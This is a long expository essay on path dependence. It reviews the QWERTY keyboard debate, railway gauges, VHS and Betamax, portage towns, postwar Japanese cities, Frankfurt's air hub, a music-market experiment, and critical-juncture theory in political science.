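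Researchers have also compared keyboards by analysing finger movements, which avoids the problem of prior training. Liebowitz and Margolis report that such studies put the two layouts within a few percentage points of each other, and that two IBM researchers found no layout with a realistic advantage over QWERTY for general typing. Galbraith and Kay cite a calculation that makes Dvorak slightly more efficient on movement time and QWERTY better at alternating between hands. In their own comparison of the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triplets, QWERTY did better than Dvorak, mainly because it alternates hands on four of the triplets. "The" and "and" alternate hands on QWERTY, whereas Dvorak puts T, H, N and D all under the right hand. But five triplets are a small sample of English. On this evidence either layout could be slightly better, but none of these studies supports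 the 20 to 40 percent advantage that Apple was advertising for Dvorak when David wrote.

### Contests and competitors

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed how QWERTY won. In a popular version of the story, a typing contest in Cincinnati on July 25, 1888 was decisive. Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, happened to use a Remington and beat a rival who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, a machine with another layout. If that were right, one man's choice of typewriter could have settled the standard, much as the dog in the road determined which side Arthur's islanders drive on.

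Reports in the *New York Times* from 1888 and 1889 show that such contests were common and that McGurrin had serious competition. A week after Cincinnati he won in New York with 95.8 words a minute, but May Orr managed 95.2 and another competitor 93.8. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne, who already held a championship with 126 words a minute, typed at 142 for five minutes in Brooklyn on a Caligraph. George McBride, also on a Caligraph, typed 129 words a minute blindfolded. The Brooklyn event was a manufacturer's demonstration and McGurrin was taking dictation, so the figures can't be used to rank the machines, but they show that people could touch-type quickly on a layout other than QWERTY.

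Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that QWERTY passed real tests. They point out that most offices buying a typewriter in the 1880s and 1890s had no typists yet. A company with a better keyboard could have trained beginners on it and placed them in jobs, as typewriter makers were still doing in 1923. The rivals were capable manufacturers, and several prospered after switching to QWERTY.

That is a good objection to the idea that QWERTY won because it had no competition. It is less convincing as proof of quality, because companies will also adopt an inferior layout if typists already know it. The Caligraph's history makes the evidence even harder to interpret. *On the Prehistory of QWERTY* (Yasuoka and Yasuoka, 2010) reports that in March 1893 five leading typewriter companies, including Remington and Caligraph, came under a single holding company, the Typewriter Trust. All five adopted QWERTY,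 and by June 1898 it was the de facto standard. If common ownership helped persuade Caligraph to drop its own keyboard, then competition for customers does not fully explain why QWERTY's strongest rival disappeared. The merger also complicates David's account, in which many separate buyers and typists produced the standard without anyone choosing it.

### Three degrees of path dependence

The dispute over typing speeds mattered to economists because they were drawing conclusions about markets from it. Paul Krugman wrote that "In QWERTY worlds, markets can't be trusted." In reply, Liebowitz and Margolis sorted claims of path dependence by how strongly each one counts against the market. Their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998) sets out three degrees.

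First-degree path dependence is persistence that does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left on a whim and does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, people choose sensibly given what they know, then learn that another choice would have been better only after it has become hard to switch. The outcome is regrettable, but nobody could have been expected to avoid it. Third-degree path dependence is a remediable error, one that people could have avoided or could still correct.

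Only the third degree counts as market failure in this scheme, because saying that a market failed implies that something else would have done better. In a second-degree case, a government with the same information would have had no better grounds for its choice. A critic therefore has to name a policy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of running it. An opportunity that has since passed can still show that a market failed, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do now.

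Liebowitz and Margolis classify David's QWERTY claim as third-degree path dependence for two reasons. David wrote that "decentralized decision making" had kept the industry on the wrong system, which suggests that a central decision could have moved the industry to a better one. He also repeated the ten-day figure, and if a switch pays for itself that quickly, correcting the error would still be profitable.

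The ten-day figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of David's theory. If it were right, retraining would have repaid its cost about 23 times in the first year. An employer with a large typing pool could have earned that return by buying new machines and retraining its own staff, without waiting for other offices to change. David argues that employers did not do this because typists could take the skill elsewhere. But typists would have had to stay only a couple of weeks to cover the cost, and few other offices had Dvorak machines on which to use the skill. Either a great many employers overlooked the gain or it was much smaller than the Navy reported, and the later experiments make the second explanation far more likely.

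The federal government had two chances to switch to Dvorak. According to Parkinson, the Navy asked for 2,000 Dvorak machines based on its experiment, and the Treasury's procurement division refused the order. Twelve years later, the General Services Administration commissioned Strong's study and kept QWERTY. The government had more than 800,000 typewriters at the time of the Navy's request, so it could have overcome much of the coordination problem by itself.

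Experiments with Dvorak's keyboard cannot show whether anyone could have chosen better in the 1890s, when the standard formed, because his keyboard did not exist yet. The Ideal did exist, but experiments with Dvorak's layout are not evidence of its merits. The economists Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl defended David in 2009, partly by asking whether people in the 1890s knew of superior alternatives. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, answers that knowing of an alternative isn't enough, and that the defenders would have to show that some other institution could have done a better job of choosing a standard.

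### David's replies

David replied with conceptual arguments rather than new typing experiments. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), he rejected the three degrees of path dependence as of limited use to historians and misleading for policy. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), he said he had declined invitations to debate the keyboard's history because he thought the argument missed the point. He considered the story an illustration, and thought path dependence would be worth studying even if QWERTY turned out to be an excellent keyboard.

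The reply is a sound defence of the concept, for the reasons the first section gives about the island's traffic, but a weaker defence of the 1985 paper. Lewin notes that David opened that paper with Cicero's demand that historians tell true stories and promised to meet it. A reader could therefore fairly take "the wrong system" as a factual claim.

David also disputed who bears the burden of proof. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked for evidence that the losses were large, and wondered why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called this test circular because it relies on the assumption that someone would already have profited by correcting any market mistake, which amounts to assuming that markets do not make lasting mistakes. He argued that economic theory gives no reason to expect the best option to win where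 there are network effects, so those who believe that it did should supply the evidence.

The charge of circularity holds when the benefit of a new layout depends on other employers changing too. No insurance company will then move first, and its failure to move is no evidence that the old layout is good. The charge fails here because a company with 3,000 typists would gain from a much faster layout even if no other employer adopted it. McCloskey's question is therefore a fair test of whether a new layout has a large advantage, though not a small one. David is right that theory creates no presumption in QWERTY's favour, but it creates none against QWERTY either, so the burden of proof falls on David, who had called QWERTY the wrong choice.

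David's most useful reply is that tests of today's keyboards leave out the costs people bore in the past. A full account would compare the layouts on heavy manual typewriters and on each later generation of machine, and would include what people spent working around a layout's defects. He calls this the cost of "path-constrained melioration", meaning improvements that people make within a system they did not choose. At each stage, these improvements can make the existing system look good enough to keep, even if another would have cost less overall. Nobody in the dispute has done this calculation for the keyboard, and David admits it would be difficult.

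In the same paper, David gives a clearer test for path dependence than he did in 1985. A historian has to show that several stable paths were open at some point, and that whatever selected one of them had little to do with the consequences that matter to us now. The selection may be rational, deliberate and even predictable. David adds that real histories usually contain a succession of such points, and that a single branch followed by permanent lock-in is an idealisation.

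### Was the layout an accident?

Later historical work has focused on why Sholes and his partners put the keys where they did. Many writers, including Parkinson, have held that Sholes deliberately slowed typists down to stop the typebars from jamming. Yasuoka and Yasuoka call this nonsense. Early customers included telegraph operators, who typed out Morse messages as they arrived and had to keep up with the sender.

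Yasuoka and Yasuoka think that these operators' needs shaped the keyboard. In American Morse code, for example, a receiver could easily confuse Z with the pair SE, so it helped to have S close to both Z and E. Other changes came from bargaining with Remington. The last changes, in 1882, moved M and swapped C and X so that Remington's sales agents could avoid some patents. The two historians find no consistent policy in these changes and regard the final layout as the accidental result of many different demands.

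In *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, Neil Kay (2013) takes the opposite view and attributes the keyboard to creative design. *Hidden in Plain Sight* explains the principle. With 26 letters and a little over 40 typebars, some letters had to hang side by side, so the aim was to choose neighbours that rarely follow each other in English. Kay tested the layout on Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. With QWERTY, neighbouring typebars had to strike in succession only 146 times, or about once in a thousand words. Dvorak's layout on the same machine would have produced 2,358 such cases, and the alphabetical order that Sholes started from would have produced even more.

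Kay's finding and Yasuoka and Yasuoka's can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. On the early machines Yasuoka and Yasuoka examined, the typebars for E and R, the second most common pair in English, were only 16 degrees apart. Kay counted only immediate neighbours, which E and R were not, because 16 degrees is two places on a ring of 44 typebars. Together, the findings suggest that the designers avoided the worst clashes without trying to keep every common pair far apart.

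Galbraith and Kay also argue that Sholes and Densmore kept the principle as a trade secret. Their main evidence is that the surviving letters hardly mention the layout and that Sholes never claimed it in a patent. But one would expect the same silence if the partners thought the order of the keys unimportant, and Densmore remarked in his 1872 letter that the change made little or no difference. The evidence for secrecy is much weaker than the evidence from the typebar counts.

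If Kay is right about the design, QWERTY was an excellent answer to typebar clashes, a problem that typewriter makers had largely solved by other means within a generation. Galbraith and Kay believe that the keyboard is therefore not a path-dependent outcome. By David's 1999 test, Kay's account instead supports calling it path-dependent, because typebar clashes have no bearing on how well the layout suits a modern typist. Kay's work does refute the claim that QWERTY was a poor choice from the beginning.

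### What the keyboard is evidence for

No one disputes that QWERTY has persisted, or that coordination helped it do so. Offices, schools and typists gained from using one layout, and manufacturers changed their machines to fit. With computers, typists no longer need a different machine to change layouts. The Apple IIc that David mentioned in 1985 had a switch that changed the keyboard to Dvorak, and almost any modern device can do the same, yet very few people use the option. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that Dvorak has little to offer. But typists still have to relearn the keys, so they would also ignore the option if Dvorak had a small advantage that was not worth a hundred hours of practice.

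We can be less sure that another layout could have won. The small number of machines in 1880 and the success of the Caligraph suggest that one could have. So do the foreign keyboards, which *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) treats as a family of related standards. France settled on AZERTY and Germany on QWERTZ, and both have lasted for more than a century. In France, the Adler typewriter had a QWERTY keyboard in 1901 and an AZERTY one by 1911, and historians have found no record of why it changed. However, these layouts differ from QWERTY by only a few keys and serve other languages. They show that a different standard could last once people had learned it, but not that the Ideal could have won the American market.

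The claim that the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard has the least support. It rested largely on the Navy study, and better-controlled evidence suggests a difference of a few percent at most, with researchers still disputing which keyboard is better. A loss that small could last indefinitely, because neither typists nor employers would have enough reason to switch.

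## Evidence from technologies, cities and experiments

The American typewriter market settled on a keyboard only once, so nobody can check whether the Ideal layout would have won on a second attempt. Railways come closer to a repeated trial, because engineers in many regions had to choose a gauge (the distance between the rails) and faced much the same technical problem each time.

### Railway gauges, reactors and videotape

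The most common railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle. Puffert explains that the engineer George Stephenson had worked with this gauge there and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. A rival team for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many early railways in Europe and North America copied Stephenson's line, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use his gauge, although engineers have usually preferred a broader one.

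A new region's railway track gauge often depended on who chose it and when. From the late 1830s, locomotive builders wanted more room for powerful engines, and railways in parts of Europe, the Americas, South Asia and Australia adopted broad gauges. Better locomotive designs soon removed much of the advantage. By the 1860s narrow gauges had become attractive because they allowed sharper curves, so lines in rugged country needed fewer bridges and tunnels. Once a region had its first lines, later ones nearly always used the same gauge, even when their engineers would have preferred another.

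North America had six railway gauges in wide use by the 1870s but quickly moved to one standard once long-distance traffic grew. Spain still has its own gauge because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. Every region that has resolved such differences has settled on one of the earliest gauges.

Railway gauge is therefore good evidence for both contingency and persistence. The evidence that the outcome is inferior is more mixed. Engineers who would choose a broader gauge today don't think the gains would justify converting. The patchwork of gauges has done more harm than the choice of standard gauge, because it makes traffic between regions slower and more expensive. Puffert attributes the patchwork to builders who could not foresee that their local lines would one day form a network, which makes it a regrettable outcome but probably not a remediable error. The patchwork came from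 many local choices, though Stephenson's had more influence than any other.

Robin Cowan made a similar argument about nuclear power in a 1990 paper that Puffert summarises. Most civilian reactors use a "light-water" design that engineers adapted from submarine power plants. Its backers rushed it into use during the Cold War because a demonstration of peaceful nuclear power had political value. Engineers learned more about the design with each reactor they built, which made it the sensible choice for the next one. Cowan thinks other designs might have turned out better with equal development, but as with Arthur's steam car, that is hard to test because nobody developed them that far. He has a stronger case that the choice was contingent, since the need for a quick demonstration had little to do with which reactor would generate electricity most cheaply.

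Home video is a more famous example but a weaker one. Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS competed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, and VHS won. Arthur attributed the result to a feedback in which rental shops stocked more films for the system with more users, which attracted more users to it. He added tentatively that if Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the market had not made the best choice. Cusumano and colleagues found in 1992 that this feedback was real but came too late to explain how VHS got ahead. They thought VHS got ahead through an earlier feedback, in which manufacturers and distributors backed it because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard.

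Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Betamax had a two-year head start over VHS, so an early lead cannot have been decisive. The two systems shared technical origins and performed almost identically, except that Sony had chosen a smaller cassette for Betamax, which at first recorded for only an hour, too short for a film or a football game. Sony slowed the tape to record for two hours, JVC's parent company Matsushita slowed the VHS tape to record for four, and the American firm RCA chose VHS. In four picture-quality tests, *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS twice and Betamax once, with one tie. Professional broadcasters, who cared more about editing than playing time, later adopted the Beta format as their standard.

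This is a convincing answer to the claim that the worse system won. It does not show that VHS was bound to win, because Sony could have chosen a larger cassette. But the two machines were so similar that most viewers had little to lose whichever won.

British coal wagons are better evidence of a costly outcome. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them in 1915 as too small, yet they stayed in use until mid-century. Van Vleck argued in 1997 that small wagons suited small deliveries and saved on road haulage, and Liebowitz and Margolis found the argument persuasive. But Scott later showed that few coal users benefited from small deliveries, and estimated that replacing the wagons with larger ones under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent.

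The railways did not replace the wagons, because collieries and other firms owned many of them. Regulations required a railway to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or compensate their owners, and replacing wagons would have saved little until most of the old ones had gone. The change came only after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry. Whether this counts as a remediable error depends on what it would have cost to change the regulations sooner, which Scott did not estimate.

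### Towns that outlived their first advantage

Towns and cities are more numerous than technical standards, so researchers can compare many of them at once. Paul Krugman's example of an accidental location is Dalton, Georgia, the centre of American carpet making. Liebowitz and Margolis object that the first carpet firm probably chose a place that suited it, and that Dalton had to compete with other carpet towns. One town's history cannot show whether accident determined where the industry settled. Most old cities are also hard to interpret because the harbour or river that drew the first settlers is still useful, so either that advantage or the city's history could explain why it lasted.

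Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, avoided this problem by studying a natural advantage that disappeared. A portage is a place where travellers had to carry boats or cargo overland, often to get around rapids. In the southeastern United States, rivers drop from higher ground to the coastal plain along a boundary called the fall line. Ocean-going ships could not get past the falls of the James River in Virginia, so tobacco growers from the interior brought their crop to the falls in small boats and sold it there. Merchants and then financial services followed, and the place became Richmond. In the nineteenth century, canals and railways removed the need to stop at the falls.

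Bleakley and Lin counted every point where a major river crosses the fall line as a portage site, even if no record shows that people traded there. Using only known trading posts would have favoured places that survived long enough to have their history written down. Bleakley and Lin then compared areas within 15 miles of these sites with other areas in the same river basins. In 2000, counties near a portage site had about two and a half times the population density of otherwise similar counties. For census tracts, which are smaller, the ratio was about three, and satellite images showed the sites about 65 percent brighter at night.

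The sizes of the towns also fit the explanation. A river that drained more land above the falls would have brought down more trade, and a 10 percent larger drainage area is associated with about 4 percent higher density at the portage today. Augusta, Georgia, stands below a large drainage area. The town at the falls of the neighbouring river, which has a small drainage area, was briefly the state capital but is about a tenth of Augusta's size. The Mississippi is so large that it has no rapids where it crosses the fall line, and no city grew up there.

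These towns did not shrink when portage ended. Counties on the fall line had, on average, 13.1 percent of the water-transport jobs along their rivers in 1880 but only 2.6 percent by 1930. Yet population became more concentrated at the old portages. Bleakley and Lin found little sign of a large asset left over from the past, such as housing or transport links, that might have kept people there. They think the towns lasted because people and firms gain from being near each other and the existing towns gave them an obvious place to gather.

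The study is strong evidence for persistence and some evidence for contingency, since many nearby sites would suit a city equally well today. But the original choice was not accidental, because merchants in 1750 had good reasons to trade at the falls. Portage towns meet David's 1999 test for path dependence because the reason for choosing their sites has almost nothing to do with the sites' usefulness now. The study does not show that the towns are in the wrong places, or that any one person's decision put them there.

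### Can maps exaggerate persistence?

Comparisons of this kind can mislead because neighbouring places resemble each other, so a thousand counties provide much less information than a thousand unrelated cases. If rainfall and church attendance both happen to fall gradually from east to west, they will look closely related across a large map, even though the pattern is a single coincidence. The economic historian Morgan Kelly argues that many findings of long persistence rest on spatially correlated data like these. A researcher can check a finding by replacing the historical variable with random noise that varies just as gradually across the map. If the noise predicts the modern outcome about as well, the original finding is weak evidence of persistence.

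Bleakley and Lin guarded against the problem by grouping areas into 53 river basins when they calculated standard errors, and the difference for counties is still nearly four times its standard error. Grouping by state or by squares on a grid led to similar conclusions. When they treated every area as independent, the standard errors became much smaller, so the problem was present in their data. They also tested imaginary portage sites farther inland on the same rivers and found smaller effects that chance could explain.

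Their design also helps answer Kelly's objection. A portage site is a small spot where a river crosses the fall line, so a gradual trend across the South would not set it apart from nearby places. The objection is stronger against studies that relate two gradually changing features of a region.

### Japanese cities after the bombing

Researchers can also test persistence by looking at what happens after a disaster. If cities owe their size to past accidents, a large enough shock might permanently shift people to other places. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, examined 303 Japanese cities after the Second World War. Allied bombers had attacked 66 cities, destroying almost half of their buildings and killing about 300,000 people. About 80 percent of the cities in the study escaped almost untouched, so they could be compared with the damaged ones.

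The damage also depended partly on luck. The crew that bombed Nagasaki had been sent to attack Kokura, but clouds hid that city. Few small events have had such a terrible immediate effect, so what happened to Nagasaki afterwards is a severe test of whether small events also fix the long-run pattern of cities.

Davis and Weinstein estimated how far bombed cities later recovered the growth they had lost relative to other cities. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of each city's wartime growth that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. An estimate of −1 means that cities made up the whole loss, and 0 means that they made up none of it. The estimate was −1.05 by 1960. After they allowed for differences in growth before the war, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The typical city had therefore regained its old relative size within 20 years. Government rebuilding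 money explained little of the recovery, because the sums were small.

One objection is that most people who left were only waiting to go home. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the best evidence against this. The bomb killed more than 20 percent of Hiroshima's people, so returning residents alone could not explain a full recovery. Fear of radiation gave newcomers a reason to stay away, and other cities of similar size were close enough to absorb the population. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer.

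Davis and Weinstein conclude that geography largely determines which places are big. Japan's population figures support this, since its regions ranked similarly by density in the year 725 and in 1998. But population became much more concentrated as Japan industrialised, which they attribute to increasing returns.

The recovery does not rule out path dependence, because roads, surviving buildings and property rights could all have guided rebuilding back to the same places, as Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007) point out in *History and Industry Location*. Studies of Germany and Vietnam also found that bombed areas recovered, although two studies by Bosker and colleagues found some lasting changes among West German cities. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes the findings on bombing as mixed.

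### The airport hub that moved to Frankfurt

Redding, Sturm and Wolf looked for a shock that lasted longer. In 1937 Berlin had the largest airport in Europe and 30.8 percent of Germany's air passengers, compared with Frankfurt's 9.5 percent. After the war East Germany surrounded West Berlin, and the hub moved to Frankfurt. By 1988 Berlin had 8.4 percent of West Germany's passengers and Frankfurt had 36.5 percent. Germany reunified in 1990, but by 2002 Berlin's share showed no sign of recovering.

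Before the war, Cologne, Hamburg and Munich had airports about the same size as Frankfurt's, so Frankfurt was not the obvious successor to Berlin. Redding and colleagues think it most likely became the hub because the US military chose it as its European air terminal in 1948. Frankfurt then became the main base for the Berlin airlift, when Western aircraft supplied the blockaded city, and got a second runway. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to one decision with a lasting effect. But the decision only helped to pick among West German cities, because the division of the country had already made Berlin a poor place for a hub.

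The move might reflect changes in the two cities, so Redding and colleagues looked for other explanations. They compared 16 European countries and found that Germany was the only one whose busiest airport in 1937 was no longer the busiest in 2002, and the only one whose busiest airport was outside its largest city. Frankfurt's location explained little of its lead. The number of passengers starting their journeys at each airport broadly matched local population and income, and Frankfurt was ahead because so many people changed planes there. The profit from moving the hub to another German city was small compared with the cost of building a new one.

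That last result also means that Frankfurt is not clearly a worse location than Berlin. Frankfurt may have remained the hub partly because its runways and terminals were already paid for, which is a trivial kind of persistence, and twelve years is a short time in the life of an airport. But each route into a hub also makes its other routes more useful, and that advantage would remain even after Frankfurt's terminals needed replacing.

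### Why the shocks had opposite effects

Although the bombing of Japan was far more violent than the closing of a border, Hiroshima recovered its position among Japanese cities, while Berlin's airport did not recover its position among German airports. This seems to be because the two shocks removed different things for different lengths of time.

| Case | What changed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
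| Japanese cities | Buildings and people were lost, but the sites kept their advantages | Heaviest attacks within five months | Former relative size regained within 20 years |
| Portage towns | The site lost its original advantage, but the town remained | Permanent | No relative decline |
| German air hub | Berlin lost its connections while Frankfurt built up its own | About 40 years | No return by 2002 |

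Arthur's model helps explain the pattern. In the running example, buyers of both types choose technology A once it is 30 ahead. If A is 100 ahead and a disaster wipes out 40 of its users, it is still 60 ahead, and every new buyer still chooses it. A large Japanese city may have been in this position after the war. Berlin's airport was in a different position because airlines had good reason to build their networks elsewhere for four decades. Few West Germans expected reunification in their lifetimes, so they had little reason to keep a place for Berlin in those networks. By the time the border opened, Frankfurt had a long lead over Berlin.

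Bleakley and Lin suggest that natural advantages differ more from place to place in Japan than in the flat American Midwest and coastal South. People will return to a site that is much better than the rest, whatever happened in between. The bombing results may therefore mean that Japanese cities had only one stable pattern, or that they had several and the bombs were not enough to move them to another. Population figures alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

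Single industries, like whole cities, can return to their old locations after an interruption. Redding and colleagues cite later work by Davis and Weinstein that found this in Japan. Whether a city or industry returns seems to depend more on how long the interruption lasted and whether a rival emerged than on how much was lost.

### The same songs in eight markets

All of these studies have to infer what would have happened otherwise. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts instead ran the same market several times. They built a website where 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a site popular with teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

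The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each joined one of eight "worlds" and could also see how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so any large difference between worlds had to come from who arrived, in what order, and how they influenced each other.

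Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds listed them in a column from most to least downloaded. In both experiments, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than chance differences between groups of independent listeners could explain. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, but the ranked list also made popular songs easier to find, so imitation alone does not account for the increase.

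Quality still limited how well or badly a song could do. The researchers measured it by the song's share of downloads among people who could not see others' choices. Better songs did better on average. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality had the least predictable ranks, while the best songs had the least predictable market shares, because a hit could be far more popular in one world than in another.

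This experiment gives the clearest evidence of contingency among these cases, because the alternative outcomes actually happened. It gives little evidence about lock-in, because each person took part only once and could ignore the crowd without penalty. The experiment also measured quality only by what similar listeners chose on their own, so it cannot show that a world with a different hit was worse off in any deeper sense.

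The experiment also helps explain why success can look inevitable afterwards. Within one world, listeners who could see each other's choices seemed to agree about which songs were good, so anyone who saw only that world might conclude that the winning songs had something the others lacked. Historians of technology are usually in the same position, because they have only one course of events to study.

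*Leading the Herd astray* reports a later experiment, with 12,207 participants, that tested whether false information could have the same effect. The researchers inverted the popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole.

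## What makes a period a critical juncture

In the music experiment, each listener had about as much influence as any other. Influence is rarely that equal in politics, where a president, a general or a court can decide for millions of people. Some of these decisions are possible only during a few unsettled months or years, so political scientists who study lasting institutions concentrate on those periods.

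### How eight Latin American countries incorporated labour

Collier and Munck break the process into five steps. It starts with antecedent conditions, the existing features that shape which options are open and who can take them. The second step is either a cleavage, which is a deep social division such as the one between owners and workers, or a sudden shock. Either can lead to the critical juncture, an episode in which people build new institutions that differ from country to country. An aftermath of reactions and counter-reactions often follows, and the institutions that endure are the legacy.

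Collier and Collier's 1991 study of labour movements, *Shaping the Political Arena*, traces these steps in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela. At first, landowners in some of these countries firmly controlled rural workers and had great influence in the state. In others they were losing that control, and peasants were organising. Class conflict was also growing in the cities and in the modern enclaves that produced for export. Workers formed unions, many of them radical, and several countries had strikes that bordered on insurrection. Politicians began to debate the "social question" of how to accommodate the workers' movement.

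The juncture in each country was its "incorporation period", the first sustained and at least partly successful attempt by the state to support and shape a labour movement. Governments legalised unions and set rules for industrial relations, and unions formed lasting ties with political parties. Some governments were authoritarian and mainly wanted to control workers and keep them out of politics, while others were more democratic, leaned left and sought workers' support. Countries in the second group also differed in whether a traditional or a populist party led the effort, and in what part peasants played.

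New labour laws set off further political responses. Where a government had mobilised workers, conservatives might push back, sometimes through an authoritarian regime, before politics returned towards the centre. Where a government had controlled workers, a political opening followed. Mahoney calls such a chain of responses a "reactive sequence". The legacy took shape only after this sequence ended. It consisted of which parties the unions supported, how strong those parties were at elections, and whether they were allowed to govern. In Argentina the legacy was a kind of instability in which the same conflict kept recurring in much the same form. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell described the country's politics from the 1950s to the 1970s as an "impossible game".

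Comparisons like this depend on difficult judgements about dates. Some specialists think Argentina's incorporation period began in the 1930s, before Juan Perón came to power, and Peru's government made significant approaches to labour in 1919 and 1920. Collier and Collier decided that neither episode qualified. With only eight countries, changing the dates for one or two could noticeably alter the pattern.

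They also had to rule out constant causes. Miners and oil workers in isolated camps tended to strike often, whatever their government had done decades earlier. So if a country had many such camps, its frequent strikes might have had little to do with the incorporation period.

The framework also distinguishes the shock from the juncture. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a shock, and the change in American law that followed is the candidate for a juncture. A large shock may produce no juncture. Collier and Collier found that even the Great Depression did not contribute directly to the developments they studied. *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* (Collier and Munck, 2022) summarises a similar result from Sidney Tarrow's comparison of the protests of 1968. The protests were most explosive in France, but a conservative reaction largely reversed the changes there, and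 the legacy was greater in Italy and the United States.

### Four tests for a critical juncture

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which choices are much more likely to affect a given outcome. This definition identifies junctures by the unusual influence of choices, whereas Collier and Munck look for new institutions. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition leads to several tests.

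Calling a period a critical juncture means little until the researcher says which institution it was critical for. A revolution may transform a country's constitution but leave its courts or tax offices much as they were. An institution can also face a critical juncture while the rest of the country is calm.

The juncture must also be short compared with the process it starts. A decade might count as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome the following year. A longer unsettled period also makes it more likely that old constraints return or new ones form, and then people's choices lose their special influence. Collier and Collier's incorporation periods lasted between nine and twenty-three years, so the longest ones fit this part of the definition poorly.

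A period can be a critical juncture even if nothing changes. If people seriously considered a different arrangement and narrowly rejected it, their choices still had unusual influence. Capoccia and Kelemen call these cases near misses. Capoccia's research on Europe between the world wars includes democracies that survived a crisis as well as ones that collapsed. A researcher who studied only the collapses might blame them on a decision that was just as common where democracy survived.

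Capoccia and Kelemen allow near misses to count as critical junctures, but Collier and Munck require a juncture to produce a major institutional innovation. By Collier and Munck's definition, a democracy that narrowly survives has not been through a critical juncture, however close it came to collapse. Capoccia and Kelemen's rule is better for anyone who wants to know when choices matter, because a decision that prevents a change can be as consequential as one that causes it.

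The last test is who decides. In Arthur's island story, drivers make many small choices that together settle which side of the road everyone uses. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in much of Europe the authorities settled it. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread French practice across much of the continent. A model that treats every choice as equally small leaves out power, so Capoccia and Kelemen advise researchers to identify the influential people and the options they had.

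### Tipping points

Gradual pressure can also produce a sudden change when it passes a threshold. Capoccia and Kelemen call this moment a tipping point and do not count it as a critical juncture. The outcome has been growing steadily more likely for a long time. Someone might still prevent it at the last minute, but earlier action could have done as much, so that moment is not a period of special influence.

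Arthur's model shows how a dramatic moment can be unimportant. In the running example, technology A wins if its lead reaches 30 and loses if it falls 20 behind, so at a lead of d its chance of winning is (d + 20)/50. The sale that takes the lead from 29 to 30 locks in the market, but it raises A's chance of winning only from 98 to 100 percent, and every earlier sale of A added the same two points.

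Some historians attribute Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote and redistributed seats in Parliament, to a long build-up of pressure. Thomas Ertman, whose study Capoccia describes in *Critical Junctures*, points out that demand for reform dated from the mid-eighteenth century but did not rise steadily. It grew in hard times and faded during national emergencies or prosperity. Ertman therefore gives more weight to decisions that a few politicians, above all Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington, made between 1827 and 1835. The uneven demand is good evidence against a steady build-up, but it doesn't show that the Act depended on Peel and Wellington, since another surge of demand might have produced a similar law later.

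### Measuring how critical a juncture was

Two historians may each have a plausible juncture for the same outcome. To compare them, Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures. The probability jump is the amount by which the juncture made the outcome more likely, with extra weight if the outcome was nearly certain afterwards. Temporal leverage is the length of time that followed the juncture compared with the length of the juncture itself. They combine the two in a score:

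Criticalness = (P₁ − P₀)/(1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁/T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The logarithm of the time ratio keeps events from getting enormous scores merely because they are old.

Capoccia and Kelemen compare a decision made years before an outcome, which raises its chance from 0.1 to 0.6, with one made a few hours before, which raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. Suppose the early decision is made during a one-year crisis and the outcome comes 20 years later. The probability part is 0.5 divided by 1.51, or 0.33, and the time part is ln 20, or about 3.0. Multiplying them gives a score of 0.99. Suppose the late decision is made in a one-hour meeting five hours before the outcome. Its score is 0.048 × 1.61, or 0.08. If the early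 crisis had lasted ten years, its score would have been 0.23.

P₀ has to be the lowest probability during the juncture so that near misses count. Suppose a democracy has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next 20 years. In a one-year crisis the chance falls to 30 percent, then returns to 90 after the country's leaders act. Comparing the chance before and after the crisis would show no change. Measured from the low point, the score is 1.63, higher than for either decision above.

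The score depends on the probability of an event that happened once, which nobody can measure. Capoccia and Kelemen say historians should not try to calculate scores for their arguments. They intend the formula as a way to see what two historians disagree about. It also leaves out the central part of their definition, that people's choices made the difference. An earthquake that destroyed a capital could produce the same jump in probability as a decision to abandon it.

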